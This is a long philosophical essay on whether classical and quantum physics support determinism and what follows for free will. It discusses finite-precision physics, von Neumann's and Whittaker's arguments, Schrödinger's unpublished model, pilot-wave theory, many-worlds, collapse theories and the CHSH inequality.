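Universal determinism, which is Laplace's thesis applied to every particle, requires the world to have an exact state at every moment and the laws to lead from that state to exactly one later state. Potter and colleagues argue that quantum mechanics rules out both. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more exact a particle's position is, the less exact its momentum must be. They take this to be a fact about the particle rather than a limit on measurement. As evidence, they cite the energy a system keeps even at absolute zero, which it would not have if its particles could come to rest in exact places. They also argue that the laws do not lead to a single later state, because the collapse of the wave function is random.

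Classical determinism is the strictest form of near-determinism, in which quantum chance never affects larger things, including neurons. Potter and colleagues call the defences of this view "Las Vegas arguments", because they are meant to show that what happens in the quantum realm stays there. The simplest defence is that classical physics, the physics of Newton and Maxwell, has proved determinism for large objects. Potter and colleagues reply, following the historian Marij van Strien, that physicists before quantum theory expected determinism or adopted it as a working rule, but never established it. Del Santo (2020), in *Indeterminism, causality and information*, similarly describes the determinism of classical physics as a tradition that physicists hand down.

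Potter and colleagues call the last picture "determinism-plus-randomness". In this picture, events follow a deterministic course except when an occasional chance event diverts them, as when a single photon sets off Compton's dynamite. Potter and colleagues think many libertarians assume this picture without noticing. Libertarians disagree about where to put the indeterminism, which seems to presuppose that the rest of the process is deterministic.

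Their alternative is "pervasive indefiniteness", the view that the state of every physical object, however large, is slightly indefinite in itself and not just imperfectly known. This makes no practical difference to a planet's orbit for a very long time, but in systems as sensitive as the weather or a brain, the indefiniteness grows until very different futures are possible. Mitchell compares an open future to a picture that becomes blurrier the further ahead one looks, rather than to the forking path that philosophers often use. If he is right, the future can be open without a device like Compton's to amplify a single quantum event.

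### Digits that have no value yet

Potter and colleagues base much of their case against classical determinism on an argument by the physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin. Physicists normally represent a position by a real number, which can have infinitely many decimal digits. In *Physics without Determinism* (2019), Del Santo and Gisin define the "principle of infinite precision" as the assumption that every physical quantity has an actual value with all its digits already fixed. They argue that classical physics is not deterministic without this assumption.

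Van der Lugt (2020), in *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics*, uses a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, to show why the digits matter. At the start, the distance from the point of suspension to the tip might be 0.36824317… times the length of the upper arm. The eighth digit makes no visible difference at first. But the motion is chaotic, meaning that small differences grow exponentially, so every digit eventually affects it.

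A simpler system, adapted from *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (Gisin, 2018), makes this easier to follow. Gisin uses binary digits, but decimals work the same way. Suppose a point lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and every second a law multiplies its position by ten and drops the whole number, so that every digit moves one place to the left and the first is lost. A point that starts at 0.36824317 moves to 0.6824317, then to 0.824317, and after seven seconds it is at 0.7. If the eighth digit had been 2 instead of 7, the starting position would have differed by only 0.00000005, but after seven seconds the point would be at 0.2. Gisin lets the left half of the line stand for rain and the right half for sunshine, so changing the eighth digit from 7 to 2 changes the weather from sunshine to rain.

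On the standard view, the eighth digit was 7 from the beginning, so sunshine was already certain. Gisin proposes that digits far enough along have no value at the start. As one of these digits moves left, it acquires a changing tendency towards one value or another, and eventually a definite value. The law is unchanged, but it no longer determines a single future because the system has no exact starting point. If the system takes a step every microsecond, as in Gisin's example, the billionth digit reaches the front after about 17 minutes.

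Gisin thinks that digits can lack values because a typical real number contains infinite information. The digits of π never end, but a short computer program can produce as many of them as anyone wants, so π contains only finite information. But there are far more real numbers than possible programs, so a real number picked at random will almost certainly have digits that no program can produce. Those digits follow no pattern, and the only way to specify the number is to list them all. Gisin repeats the mathematician Émile Borel's observation that a single real number could encode the answers to every yes-or-no question that anyone could ask in any language.

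A finite region of space, however, can hold only a finite amount of information, a limit physicists call the Bekenstein bound. Storing information takes energy, and too much energy in too small a space produces a black hole. Gisin concludes that the position of the centre of a marble in a one-cubic-centimetre box cannot be a typical real number.

Del Santo and Gisin replace real numbers with "finite information quantities". Each is a list of propensities, one for every binary digit, and a propensity *q* is an objective tendency of that digit to become 1. The early digits have propensities of 0 or 1, so they are already definite. Later ones might have a propensity of 0.3, and beyond some point they all have a propensity of one half. The information in each digit is

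I = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A definite digit contains one bit, a digit with a propensity of 0.3 contains about 0.12 bits, and a digit with a propensity of 0.5 contains none. The list of propensities never ends, but the total information is finite. Two systems with identical lists can later behave differently.

Critics raised problems with treating the digits as independent, as this definition does. Del Santo and Gisin revised the definition in their *Reply to a "Comment on 'Physics without determinism'"* (2020), while admitting that fundamental questions remain open.

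Del Santo and Gisin also acknowledge a "classical measurement problem". If someone remeasures a length with a better instrument, the original digits stay the same and new ones appear. The theory has to explain when and how the new digits became definite. They leave open whether this happens spontaneously or only when something larger, such as a measuring instrument, requires a definite value. In *Which features of quantum physics are not fundamentally quantum*, they argue that several other supposedly quantum puzzles also arise in classical physics if it is indeterministic.

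### Whether finite information implies an open future

The argument does not show that finite information requires undetermined digits. Del Santo and Gisin note that using only fractions would remove the infinite information but leave every digit fixed in advance. For example, 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, and anyone can work out its billionth digit by division. They object that fractions would rule out a perfect square with sides of length 1, because its diagonal, √2, is not a fraction. But a finite program can compute √2 to any number of digits. If a finite program could also specify the exact starting state of the world, and the laws were deterministic and computable, the world could have finite information and only one future. A real number picked at random would almost certainly not be computable, but nobody has shown that the state of the world was picked this way.

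It is also unclear whether the Bekenstein bound limits how exact the state of a region can be, or only how much information people can store there and read out again. In standard quantum theory these are different, as the photon at the mirror shows. A mirror can reflect any proportion of light, so the numbers in the photon's wave function can vary continuously, yet detectors on the two paths provide at most one bit of information per photon. Gisin could reply that the numbers in the wave function are not exact either, but he would need a further argument. Van der Lugt, who is sympathetic to finite precision, considers some of the common information-based arguments against real numbers incorrect or at least incomplete.

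Kwok (2020), in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, objects that Del Santo and Gisin confuse a quantity with the number that represents it. A pencil's length is one number in centimetres and another in inches, and neither number is physically part of the pencil. A determinist needs the pencil to have only a definite length, not an infinite string of digits inside it. Van der Lugt's pendulum number weakens the point about units, because it is a ratio of two lengths and stays the same in any unit. But the distinction between a quantity and its representation is sound, so Del Santo and Gisin still need to show that a definite length itself contains infinite information. Kwok admits that he has not shown the opposite.

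Gisin thinks a different kind of mathematics would make indeterminism easier to express. In the intuitionistic mathematics that L. E. J. Brouwer developed in the early twentieth century, a number can be a process that develops over time, with later digits still to come. According to Gisin's *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics* (2020), this mathematics and the ordinary kind always agree on the results of computations. Van der Lugt tried to formulate finite-precision mechanics in intuitionistic terms but ran into what he cautiously calls conceptual contradictions. He then outlined a version in ordinary mathematics. So the dispute is also about whether the later digits of physical quantities already have values, and either answer needs support from outside mathematics.

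Experiments cannot provide that support. As van der Lugt explains, measuring a digit makes it physically relevant, and in the finite-precision theory relevant digits have definite values, so no experimenter could find a digit without a value. Del Santo and Gisin say that the results of both classical and quantum physics fit either a deterministic or an indeterministic framework, and that the choice between the two frameworks is metaphysical. Potter and colleagues make the much stronger claim that an exact state would violate physical law.

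Still, the argument undermines a common reason for believing in determinism. If an indeterministic version of classical physics makes all the same predictions, the success of the deterministic version is no evidence for determinism. Gisin calls the later digits the hidden variables of classical physics, because they make the theory deterministic by moving all the randomness back to the beginning, as if "God played all dice at the big-bang". But the argument doesn't settle whether determinism is true, so Potter and colleagues have to rely on quantum mechanics to show that it is false.

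### Objections from physics

Potter and colleagues discuss deterministic quantum theories only briefly, saying that nobody has found any evidence for hidden variables and that Bell's theorem seems to rule them out. The theorem does not rule out hidden variables if distant particles can influence one another instantly, as they do in pilot-wave theory. Potter's doctoral thesis, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025), which includes a revised version of the paper, adds the words "under locality" to the claim. This makes the claim more accurate, but it no longer excludes pilot-wave theory. The appeal to the uncertainty principle doesn't exclude pilot-wave theory either, because in that theory particles have exact positions that experimenters cannot fully know.

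Del Santo and Gisin have a better argument against pilot-wave theory, although it depends on their doubtful premise about information. The theory is deterministic only if the particles' positions are infinitely precise, so with finite information it becomes indeterministic too. They note that under many-worlds, every possible value of an unsettled digit would instead occur, each in a different world.

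Potter and colleagues reject many-worlds partly because it does not explain why only one possibility occurs in the universe we experience. This objection is hasty, because the theory implies that the observers in each branch see only one result. Potter and colleagues also argue, citing work by Ellis and the physicist Barbara Drossel, that a single Schrödinger equation cannot describe the whole universe. If that is right, many-worlds has a serious problem, but the claim needs a longer defence than they give it.

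Potter and colleagues reply at more length to an objection about unitarity, the property of the Schrödinger equation that preserves information, so that physicists can in principle recover earlier states from later ones. They accept that unitarity holds until something actually happens. When one possibility becomes fact, they say, the world gains information about which one it is but loses information about the earlier probabilities, which nobody can recover from the result. This answers the objection if collapse is a real physical process. Defenders of pilot-wave theory and many-worlds deny that it is, so the reply gives them no reason to change their minds.

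A related objection appeals to the symmetry in time that Hoefer uses, which suggests that the world never creates or destroys information. Potter and colleagues answer that the symmetry belongs to the equations and not to the world. They correctly point out that physicists have to add irreversible and random elements to calculate how real systems behave. But physicists would also have to do so in a deterministic world with too many particles to track.

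Potter and colleagues also reject the block universe, because it does not explain why there is a present. They prefer an "evolving block universe", which grows as the indefinite future becomes definite. However, they could accept the ordinary block universe and still deny determinism. A block can contain two photons that meet the same mirror in exactly the same state and reach different detectors. All these events would be equally real, but the earlier ones and the laws would not fix the later ones.

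### Where control comes from

If the future is open in the way Potter and colleagues describe, physics allows Nora to stay in bed even though she gets up at five to keep her promise. They would therefore ask how she prevented that and all the other possibilities from happening, rather than whether she could have stayed in bed.

In a thesis chapter they wrote together, Potter and Mitchell answer that the laws governing the particles leave a range of possibilities, which a system's organisation narrows. The electrons in a computer obey the laws of physics, but where they flow also depends on the hardware and the program. Similarly, natural selection has favoured organisms whose organisation helps them survive, and nervous systems help by guiding behaviour. A person only has to make what she wants happen at the level of detail she cares about, without controlling every molecule in her brain.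 Her control makes an outcome likely but doesn't guarantee it.

This is a plausible account of how people act reliably with noisy brains. It also explains why Smart need not worry about eating a slug, since a well-organised brain keeps small disturbances from producing pointless actions. But Potter and Mitchell think the account requires indeterminism, because otherwise the particles and their laws would leave the organisation with no effect of its own. Their own example suggests otherwise, since a program would direct the electrons just as well in a deterministic world, and engineers try to protect computers from random disturbances. A sailor can likewise hold a course against gusts of wind whether the gusts are random or were determined by the weather a week ago.

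*The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a 2025 commentary on Potter and Mitchell's chapter, similarly objects that if organisms must constrain indeterminism to have control, then indeterminism does not make their choices more up to them. Its claim that controlling a choice means necessitating it goes too far, since the sailor controls the boat even if a freak gust could still defeat her. But she controls it by correcting for the gusts, and their randomness adds nothing to her control.

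Potter and Mitchell also have to say whether organisation changes the probabilities that physics gives. This is a new form of Goff's objection to Mitchell. A complete description of the particles in Nora's brain already includes how they are arranged. If physics gives a probability for each outcome from that description, those probabilities already reflect her organisation. If her organisation changes them further, that is what Pereboom calls overriding. Potter and Mitchell answer objections about probability by appealing to real-time cognition, but the same question arises at every step of a decision, however long it takes.

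Del Santo and Gisin's idea that a higher level can make a lower one definite does not solve this problem. A detector may explain why a photon ends up on one path instead of remaining in a superposition, but it does not determine which path. Similarly, the needs of a whole brain might explain why an unsettled quantity takes a definite value at a certain moment, but not why it takes the value that leads Nora to get up.

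Mitchell wants more than reliable control. In a reply to Sapolsky, he accepts that beliefs and desires inform what people do but denies that they completely determine it. If they did, he writes, we would have "so much control that we end up with no choice". Yet if Nora's reasons leave the outcome open, her organisation can explain why she nearly always keeps her promises but not why she broke this one. Potter and Mitchell concede that some versions of the luck objection are right about the limits of control, but deny that people therefore have no control. Mackie's compatibilist can say the same without adding that freedom requires an open future.

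McKenna (2025) argues that compatibilists face the luck problem too, and that responsiveness to reasons, which they commonly appeal to, is not enough to solve it. If he is right, an open future would not give compatibilists a reason to become libertarians, but they would have to explain how someone can control a choice that her reasons did not settle.

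## The view that quantum mechanics is deterministic underneath

Potter and colleagues' case against determinism relies on collapse, the step in which a superposition gives way to a single result. If collapse is a real and random event, determinism is false, but nobody observes collapse. Experimenters observe results, such as a click in one of two detectors behind a half-silvered mirror, and count how often each occurs. When two photons in the same quantum state trigger different detectors, most physicists infer that nothing determined which detector would click. According to pilot-wave theory, however, the photons differed in a way that the quantum state leaves out. According to many-worlds, both detectors clicked each time, in different branches of the universe. Both theories are deterministic, and their supporters expect the same results from these experiments as everyone else. Quantum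 experiments therefore refute determinism only if there is another reason to reject both theories.

For about twenty years, most physicists thought they had a mathematical proof that no theory like pilot-wave theory could exist.

### Von Neumann's proof

The mathematician John von Neumann published the proof in 1932. He asked whether a large collection of systems in the same quantum state could be a mixture of smaller groups, each with its own values of some hidden variables that fixed the result of every measurement. He concluded that this was impossible unless quantum mechanics was "objectively false".

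His argument depends on an assumption about averages. If R and S are two physical quantities, and Exp(R) is the average result of measuring R on many systems, he assumed that

Exp(R + S) = Exp(R) + Exp(S).

This rule is trivial when someone can measure R and S together, because they can add the two results each time. More surprisingly, it also holds in quantum mechanics for quantities that nobody can measure together. Von Neumann assumed it would hold within the smaller groups too.

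Spin shows why this assumption is too strong. For some particles, measuring the spin along any axis gives either +1 or −1, in suitable units. In quantum mechanics, the spin along a diagonal axis is the horizontal spin plus the vertical spin, divided by √2. Suppose hidden variables fix all three results for a particle. Then von Neumann's rule requires the diagonal result to be (±1 ± 1)/√2, which can be √2, 0 or −√2 but never +1 or −1. So no hidden variables can satisfy the rule. But experiments support the rule only for averages over many particles. If the particles' diagonal spin is always +1, about 85 per cent of horizontal measurements give +1, and so do about 85 per cent of vertical ones. Each average is then about 0.71, and their sum divided by √2 is 1, as the rule requires, even though no individual particle's values can satisfy it.

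The German mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann identified the faulty assumption in 1935 and wrote that the proof "stands or falls" with it. Mermin and Schack explain her reasoning in *Homer nodded* (2018). The rule holds for the whole collection, but that doesn't show that it holds for groups selected by a newly discovered feature. Assuming that it does amounts to assuming that no such feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann was supposed to prove. Almost nobody noticed her criticism, and the physicist John Bell made it again in 1966.

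Dieks argues in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018) that Hermann and Bell both misread von Neumann, and that he meant to exclude only hidden variables that fit within the mathematical framework of quantum theory. Mermin and Schack reject this defence. The dispute matters more for von Neumann's reputation than for determinism, because on either reading the proof leaves some deterministic theories possible.

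### Schrödinger's unpublished model

In 1943 the British mathematician Edmund Whittaker added a simpler argument. When polarised light meets a polariser at an angle φ to its polarisation, each photon passes with probability cos²φ. If each photon carried a hidden instruction either to pass or to be reflected, a share cos²φ of them would have to carry the instruction to pass. But an experimenter could turn the polariser while the photons were on their way, and their instructions would then give the wrong proportions. Whittaker concluded that no hidden variables could explain the results, and a dispute followed in the journal *Nature* in 1944 and 1945.

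Erwin Schrödinger, who had discovered the equation for the wave function, drafted a reply but never published it. Del Santo (2026), in *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944–45 debate*, printed the first transcription in October 2026. Schrödinger thought Whittaker had gone wrong by allowing the hidden variable only two values. In his own model, each photon carries a number *x* between 0 and 1, with all values equally common, and it passes the polariser if

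x ≥ sin²φ.

At 30 degrees, sin²φ is 0.25, so three quarters of the photons pass, as quantum mechanics predicts. At 60 degrees it is 0.75, so one quarter pass. A photon with *x* = 0.5 would pass at 30 degrees but not at 60. The model still works if someone turns the polariser just before the photon arrives, because the result depends on both *x* and the angle.

The photons that pass all have high values of *x*, so a second polariser would give the wrong proportions. Schrödinger therefore added a rule that changes each number as the photon passes:

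x′ = (x − sin²φ)/cos²φ.

For example, a photon with *x* = 0.5 has *x′* = 1/3 after passing through a polariser at 30 degrees. The rule spreads the remaining values evenly between 0 and 1 again, and it is deterministic.

The physicist Heinrich Pelzer had already published a similar model in 1944, though without an exact rule for how each photon's value changes. Del Santo thinks this may be why Schrödinger left his reply unpublished. Both models are artificial and cover only single photons meeting polarisers, but they are enough to refute Whittaker. Del Santo also points out that Whittaker's difficulty has nothing to do with quantum mechanics. If someone can raise or lower the floor while an ordinary coin is in the air, a single instruction to land heads or tails cannot fix the result of the toss either.

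Schrödinger preferred indeterminism, so he did not write the reply out of a belief in determinism. He thought that evidence and logic could never prove either view impossible, and could at best show that one of them was "extremely inconvenient". His reason for preferring indeterminism was older than quantum mechanics. The regularities that first gave scientists the idea of a law of nature had turned out to be statistical, and he thought it simpler not to assume a second, strict kind of law beneath them. In *Was Schrödinger ever a determinist?*, Del Santo and Gisin (2026) describe him as a radical indeterminist. Yet defenders of many-worlds now base their determinism on his equation.

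### Pilot-wave theory

A complete deterministic theory already existed in outline. The French physicist Louis de Broglie presented it in 1927 and soon gave it up, and the American physicist David Bohm rediscovered it in 1952. Bell, who became its main advocate, wrote that in Bohm's papers he "saw the impossible done".

In pilot-wave theory, the complete state of a system consists of its wave function ψ and the actual position of every particle. The wave function always follows the Schrödinger equation and never collapses. A second law, the guiding equation, says how the particles move. For one particle on a line, at position X, it is

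dX/dt = (ħ/m) Im[(∂ψ/∂x)/ψ], evaluated at x = X.

Here *m* is the particle's mass, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and Im means the imaginary part of the expression in brackets. The particle's velocity depends on how rapidly the wave's phase (its stage in the cycle of crests and troughs) changes with position at the particle's location. With many particles, ψ depends on all their positions, so the velocity of each particle depends on where all the others are at that instant, however far away they are. Many physicists dislike this because it fits badly with relativity, but Bell's theorem suggests that a hidden-variable theory can hardly avoid it.

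The two laws together are deterministic, so supporters of the theory account for the probabilities by assuming that the particles' starting positions are random, with a probability density of |ψ|². This is the "quantum equilibrium" hypothesis. Under the two laws, if positions have this distribution at one time, they will have it at all later times. Since any measurement ends with something in a definite place, such as a pointer on a dial, the theory gives the same probabilities as the Born rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics* compares quantum equilibrium to the thermal equilibrium of a gas, and notes that physicists still disagree about how to justify either.

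These probabilities express ignorance, as with a tossed coin, but better instruments cannot reduce it. Allori and Bricmont (2025) explain in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* that an experimenter can learn about a system only by making it interact with something that is not already in equilibrium with it. If everything in the world is in quantum equilibrium, including the instruments and the experimenter, nothing can reveal a particle's position more precisely than |ψ|² allows. Laplace's imaginary intelligence could still know the positions, because by definition it needs no instruments.

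### The half-silvered mirror again

The usual form of the guiding equation is for particles with mass, so it is easier to replace the photon at the mirror with an electron that meets a sudden step in potential energy. The electron's wave partly passes the step and partly reflects from it, just as light does at the mirror. Norsen (2012), in *The Pilot-Wave Perspective on Quantum Scattering and Tunneling*, works through this case. If *r* is the electron's speed beyond the step divided by its speed before it, the probability of passing is

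4r/(1 + r)².

A step that slows the electron to about 17 per cent of its original speed makes this one half.

The wave arrives as a packet, and the electron is somewhere inside it. The electron's position fixes its velocity, so two possible paths can never cross. If they did, the same position would lead to two different futures. One critical path therefore separates the electrons that pass from those that reflect. When the probability of passing is one half, this path starts in the middle of the packet, so an electron in the front half passes and an electron in the rear half reflects. Two electrons with identical wave functions can go different ways because they started at different places in the packet.

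Pilot-wave theory also explains why every photon leaves by the same exit when an experimenter brings the two paths together at a second half-silvered mirror. The particle takes one path, but its wave takes both. At the second mirror, the two parts of the wave cancel at one exit, so the wave guides the particle to the other.

Spin measurements work differently, because in this theory a particle has no spin value before it is measured. A suitable magnet splits the wave packet in two, and the particle goes up or down depending on where it started. If the experimenter reverses the magnet's polarity without changing its shape, a particle that starts in the same place will often still go up, but going up now counts as the opposite spin. The result therefore depends on the apparatus as well as the particle. Von Neumann's proof does not rule out the theory, because results that depend on the apparatus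 do not have to add up as he assumed.

### What this does to the argument for freedom

Allori and Bricmont reject the argument that quantum mechanics has refuted determinism and therefore made room for free will. First, pilot-wave theory accounts for the same experiments with deterministic laws, so the experiments have not refuted determinism. Second, indeterminism would not give anyone control. Suppose a writer had a 40 per cent chance of writing one sentence and a 60 per cent chance of writing another. The future would be open, but in their view the laws, rather than the writer, would govern which sentence appeared.

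The first objection is sound. It does not show that determinism is true, but anyone who bases free will on quantum indeterminacy needs a reason to think that pilot-wave theory is false, and its predictions cannot provide one if they match those of other interpretations. The second is a brief version of the luck objection and is open to the same replies. Allori and Bricmont also write as if compatibilists needed determinism. Hobart did, but Mackie and most other compatibilists today don't, so whether pilot-wave theory is right matters little to them.

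### Whether anyone could test it

Experiments that seem to test pilot-wave theory are usually less decisive than they look. In 2011, physicists used very gentle measurements to reconstruct average paths for photons passing through two slits, and the paths matched those of pilot-wave theory. This doesn't confirm the theory, because standard quantum mechanics predicts the same results. In July 2025, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, physicists argued that the speed of particles tunnelling through a barrier did not fit the theory. But in quantum equilibrium, both theories predict the same readings for such an experiment, so readings that agree with standard quantum mechanics can't count against pilot-wave theory. They may still count against a particular way of calculating the particles' speed.

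Antony Valentini, a physicist at Imperial College London, thinks there may be a real test. He regards quantum mechanics as a special case of a wider pilot-wave physics, in which particles need not be in quantum equilibrium. A cup of coffee now at room temperature may have started out hot. Similarly, particles may have had a different distribution in the very early universe and settled into |ψ|² later. If so, the Born rule would have failed at first, and traces of this might survive in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

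In an interview for Scientific American's *A 100-year-old theory might explain what's wrong with quantum mechanics*, Valentini says that some reported irregularities in this radiation are of the kind he would expect, but that the data are too noisy for firm conclusions and the matter probably won't be settled for another ten years or so. A clear departure from the Born rule would be a serious problem for standard quantum mechanics. It would also mean that the ignorance behind quantum probabilities was a result of the universe's history, and that someone who found matter out of equilibrium could overcome it. Finding no departure would not threaten pilot-wave theory, since most of its supporters never expected one.

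### Many-worlds

The American physicist Hugh Everett proposed a different deterministic theory in 1957. He added nothing to the wave function and simply left out collapse. If the Schrödinger equation applies to everything, it also applies to detectors and the people who read them. After a photon meets the half-silvered mirror, the state of the whole arrangement becomes

ψ = (1/√2) (photon transmitted, first detector clicks, observer sees the first click) + (1/√2) (photon reflected, second detector clicks, observer sees the second click).

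The two terms soon stop affecting each other in any noticeable way, because the detectors interact with air, light and everything else around them. Physicists call this decoherence. From then on, each term behaves like a separate world, or branch, containing an observer who remembers seeing only one click.

The universe has one wave function, whose state at any time fixes its state at every other time. Nothing random happens when the photon meets the mirror. Afterwards there are two observers, each of whom sees a different detector click. That is the only reason an intelligence that knew the complete state of the universe could not predict which detector the observer would see click.

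### What probability means if everything happens

It is hard to see how a result that is certain to occur can have a probability of one half. One answer is that after the split, until the observers look at the detectors, each of them is in one branch but does not know which, and can reasonably ask how likely it is to be the first branch.

Even so, the theory has to explain where the probabilities come from. Suppose a different mirror lets 90 per cent of the light through. If the two possible results counted equally, each would have a probability of one half, but experimenters find that 90 per cent of photons pass. There is also no natural way to count branches. If a later event splits one of the two branches in two, that result's share of the branches rises from one half to two thirds, although the mirror has not changed.

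The physicist David Deutsch tried to derive the right numbers from principles of rational choice, and the philosopher David Wallace developed the argument. The idea is easiest to see with a mirror that gives the transmitted term a squared magnitude of 2/3 and the reflected term 1/3:

1. If two terms have equal magnitude, a rational person should not care which of them contains a prize, because swapping the prizes leaves an equivalent situation.
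2. The transmitted term can be divided into two equal parts, each with a squared magnitude of 1/3.
3. There are now three equal parts, so each should count for one third in the person's decisions.
4. Two of the three parts contain a transmitted photon, so transmission should count for two thirds.

Zurek's derivation gives probabilities that agree with the Born rule, but critics disputed it from the start. In 2003, *On Zurek's derivation of the Born rule* reached no firm conclusion about whether the derivation worked.

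Zhang (2026), in *Summing to Uncertainty*, a paper from the University of Oxford, examines five derivations of the Born rule, including this one. Zhang argues that each of them needs an assumption called additivity, which means that the probability of getting one or other of several exclusive results is the sum of their separate probabilities. The fourth step above uses it when it adds one third to one third. The assumption sounds too obvious to need stating, but Zhang shows that two other common assumptions do not imply it. A rule could give each of two results a value of 1/4 and still give the value 1 to getting either of them. This rule gives certainty the value 1, and the value of a result does not depend on what else someone measures, yet the values don't add up. (Von Neumann's assumption was different, since it concerned quantities that nobody can measure together.)

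Zhang concludes that nobody can derive the Born rule from the non-probabilistic parts of quantum mechanics alone. This is a problem for supporters of many-worlds who hoped to get probability from only the Schrödinger equation. They can reply that additivity is a small assumption because it is part of what anyone means by probability. But assuming additivity does not answer critics who ask why anything should behave like a probability at all in a world where every result occurs. The theory is still deterministic, because Zhang's result concerns how people should assign probabilities to branches, and their choice does not affect how the wave function evolves.

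### Whether Nora could have stayed in bed

Nora, who promised to drive a friend to the airport, had a 99 per cent chance of getting up and a 1 per cent chance of staying in bed. If many-worlds is true and these are quantum probabilities, she does both. In branches with 99 per cent of the total weight (the sum of the squared magnitudes of the branches' amplitudes), a successor of Nora gets up, and in the rest another successor stays in bed. This may suggest that the Nora who got up could have done otherwise, since someone with exactly the same past did.

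Van Inwagen has a different ability in mind. He thinks a free person faces several possible futures, only one of which will become actual. In many-worlds, the past and the laws allow only one future for the universe as a whole, and that future contains both Noras, so the consequence argument applies to the complete set of branches. If Nora has no choice about the remote past or the laws, she has no choice about which branches there will be or how much weight each will have. The other Nora does not make her any freer, just as taking different paths in different branches does not make a photon free.

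A compatibilist can keep the usual account, on which Nora could have stayed in bed if, for example, she would have done so had her friend cancelled. In many-worlds, this means that if the friend had cancelled, the branches in which Nora went back to sleep would have had nearly all the weight. Her reasons still make a difference. Someone who stopped deliberating because every choice will be made somewhere would repeat the fatalist's mistake, since the weight of each choice depends partly on how people deliberate.

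The many-worlds interpretation makes the luck objection more vivid. Philosophers usually compare Nora with a merely possible woman who was identical to her until the moment of decision. In many-worlds the second woman is real, and nothing in their shared past explains why one of them rather than the other has to apologise. Still, the Nora who stayed in bed can hardly excuse herself by saying that someone else kept the promise in another branch, because the friend in her own branch missed the flight.

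### Theories in which collapse is real

Spontaneous-collapse theories are fully indeterministic. In 1986 the physicists GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed changing the Schrödinger equation so that a particle's wave function occasionally collapses to a small region at random, whether or not anyone is measuring it. They suggested a rate of about 10⁻¹⁶ collapses per second for each particle, or one every 300 million years or so. A single photon or electron would behave almost exactly as ordinary quantum mechanics predicts. But a speck of dust with 10²⁰ particles would undergo about 10,000 collapses every second, and because its particles hold together, each collapse would fix the position of the whole speck. At the half-silvered mirror, a superposition would last until it involved enough of a detector's particles, and then one result would occur, which even the complete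 earlier state of the world would not have determined.

Because these theories change the equation, they make slightly different predictions from ordinary quantum mechanics, and experimenters have looked for the difference in two main ways. One is to put larger and larger objects into superposition, since collapse should destroy the interference between the alternatives if the object is big enough. In 2019, physicists in Vienna still found interference with molecules of up to about 2,000 atoms. The other is to look for the faint radiation that charged particles should give off when random collapses jostle them. In 2020, a team using a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported less radiation than predicted by the simplest version of a theory in which gravity causes collapse.

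These experiments have excluded some collapse theories and narrowed the range for others, but they have not found any sign of collapse. The collapse rate that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber suggested is still too low to detect. Finding the predicted effects would be strong evidence against both pilot-wave theory and many-worlds in their present forms, because both require the Schrödinger equation to hold without exception.

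### What physicists believe

Scientific American reports that in 2025 *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and received over 1,100 responses. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) analyses a separate survey by *Physics Magazine*, which had 1,675 participants.

| Preferred interpretation | *Nature* | *Physics Magazine* |
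|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | 35.7% |
| Many-worlds | 15% | 11.0% |
| Pilot-wave theory | 7% | 5.8% |
| Spontaneous collapse | about 4% | 6.5% |

In the *Nature* survey, another 17 per cent chose views on which quantum mechanics describes only what people know. In the *Physics Magazine* survey, 9.2 per cent chose QBism, one such view, and 13.4 per cent had no opinion. Neither survey used a random sample of physicists. Earlier polls were much smaller. *Has Anything Changed?* (2025) reports that Copenhagen came first in a poll at a 1997 workshop, with 27 per cent of the votes from 48 people.

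The two deterministic theories together have the support of 22 per cent in one survey and about 17 per cent in the other. The rest do not necessarily believe in real chance. Of the *Nature* respondents, 24 per cent thought their preferred interpretation was correct, while the others considered it merely adequate or useful. Of those who chose Copenhagen, 63 per cent said the wave function is just information about the probabilities of results, and 29 per cent said it represents something real. Someone who thinks the wave function is only information can use the Born rule without taking a position on whether something else determines the results.

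## Bell tests and the experimenter's free choice

A theorem that John Bell published in 1964 excludes any theory, deterministic or not, that meets two conditions: what happens to one particle has no immediate effect on a distant one, and the particles' hidden properties are unrelated to what experimenters choose to measure. Many writers think that tests of the theorem have ruled out deterministic theories such as pilot-wave theory, but determinism remains possible because a determinist can reject either condition. Rejecting the one about experimenters' choices has led physicists into a dispute about free will.

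### The CHSH bound

Suppose a source repeatedly sends out two photons, one to Alice and one to Bob, who are far apart. Alice and Bob each have a polarising device with two possible settings, and each measurement gives +1 or −1. The photons are entangled, meaning quantum mechanics describes them with one joint state rather than a separate state for each.

Suppose also that each pair leaves the source with hidden variables that fix all four possible results. Call these A₁ and A₂ for Alice's two settings, and B₁ and B₂ for Bob's. For any one pair, consider

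S = A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂).

If B₁ and B₂ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2, and if they are opposite, the reverse is true. A₁ and A₂ can change only the sign, so S is always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published this version of Bell's result in 1969, and physicists call it the CHSH inequality.

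Alice and Bob can't measure S for a single pair, because each can use only one setting at a time. They measure many pairs, find the average product for each of the four combinations of settings, and combine the four averages.

For a suitable entangled state, quantum mechanics predicts that the two results agree with probability cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the settings. If Alice chooses between 0 and 45 degrees, and Bob between 22.5 and −22.5 degrees, the settings differ by 22.5 degrees in three of the four combinations, and the results agree about 85 per cent of the time. In the fourth, the settings differ by 67.5 degrees and the results agree about 15 per cent of the time. The average products are therefore about 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71, which gives S = 2√2, or about 2.83, a value that no set of predetermined results can produce.

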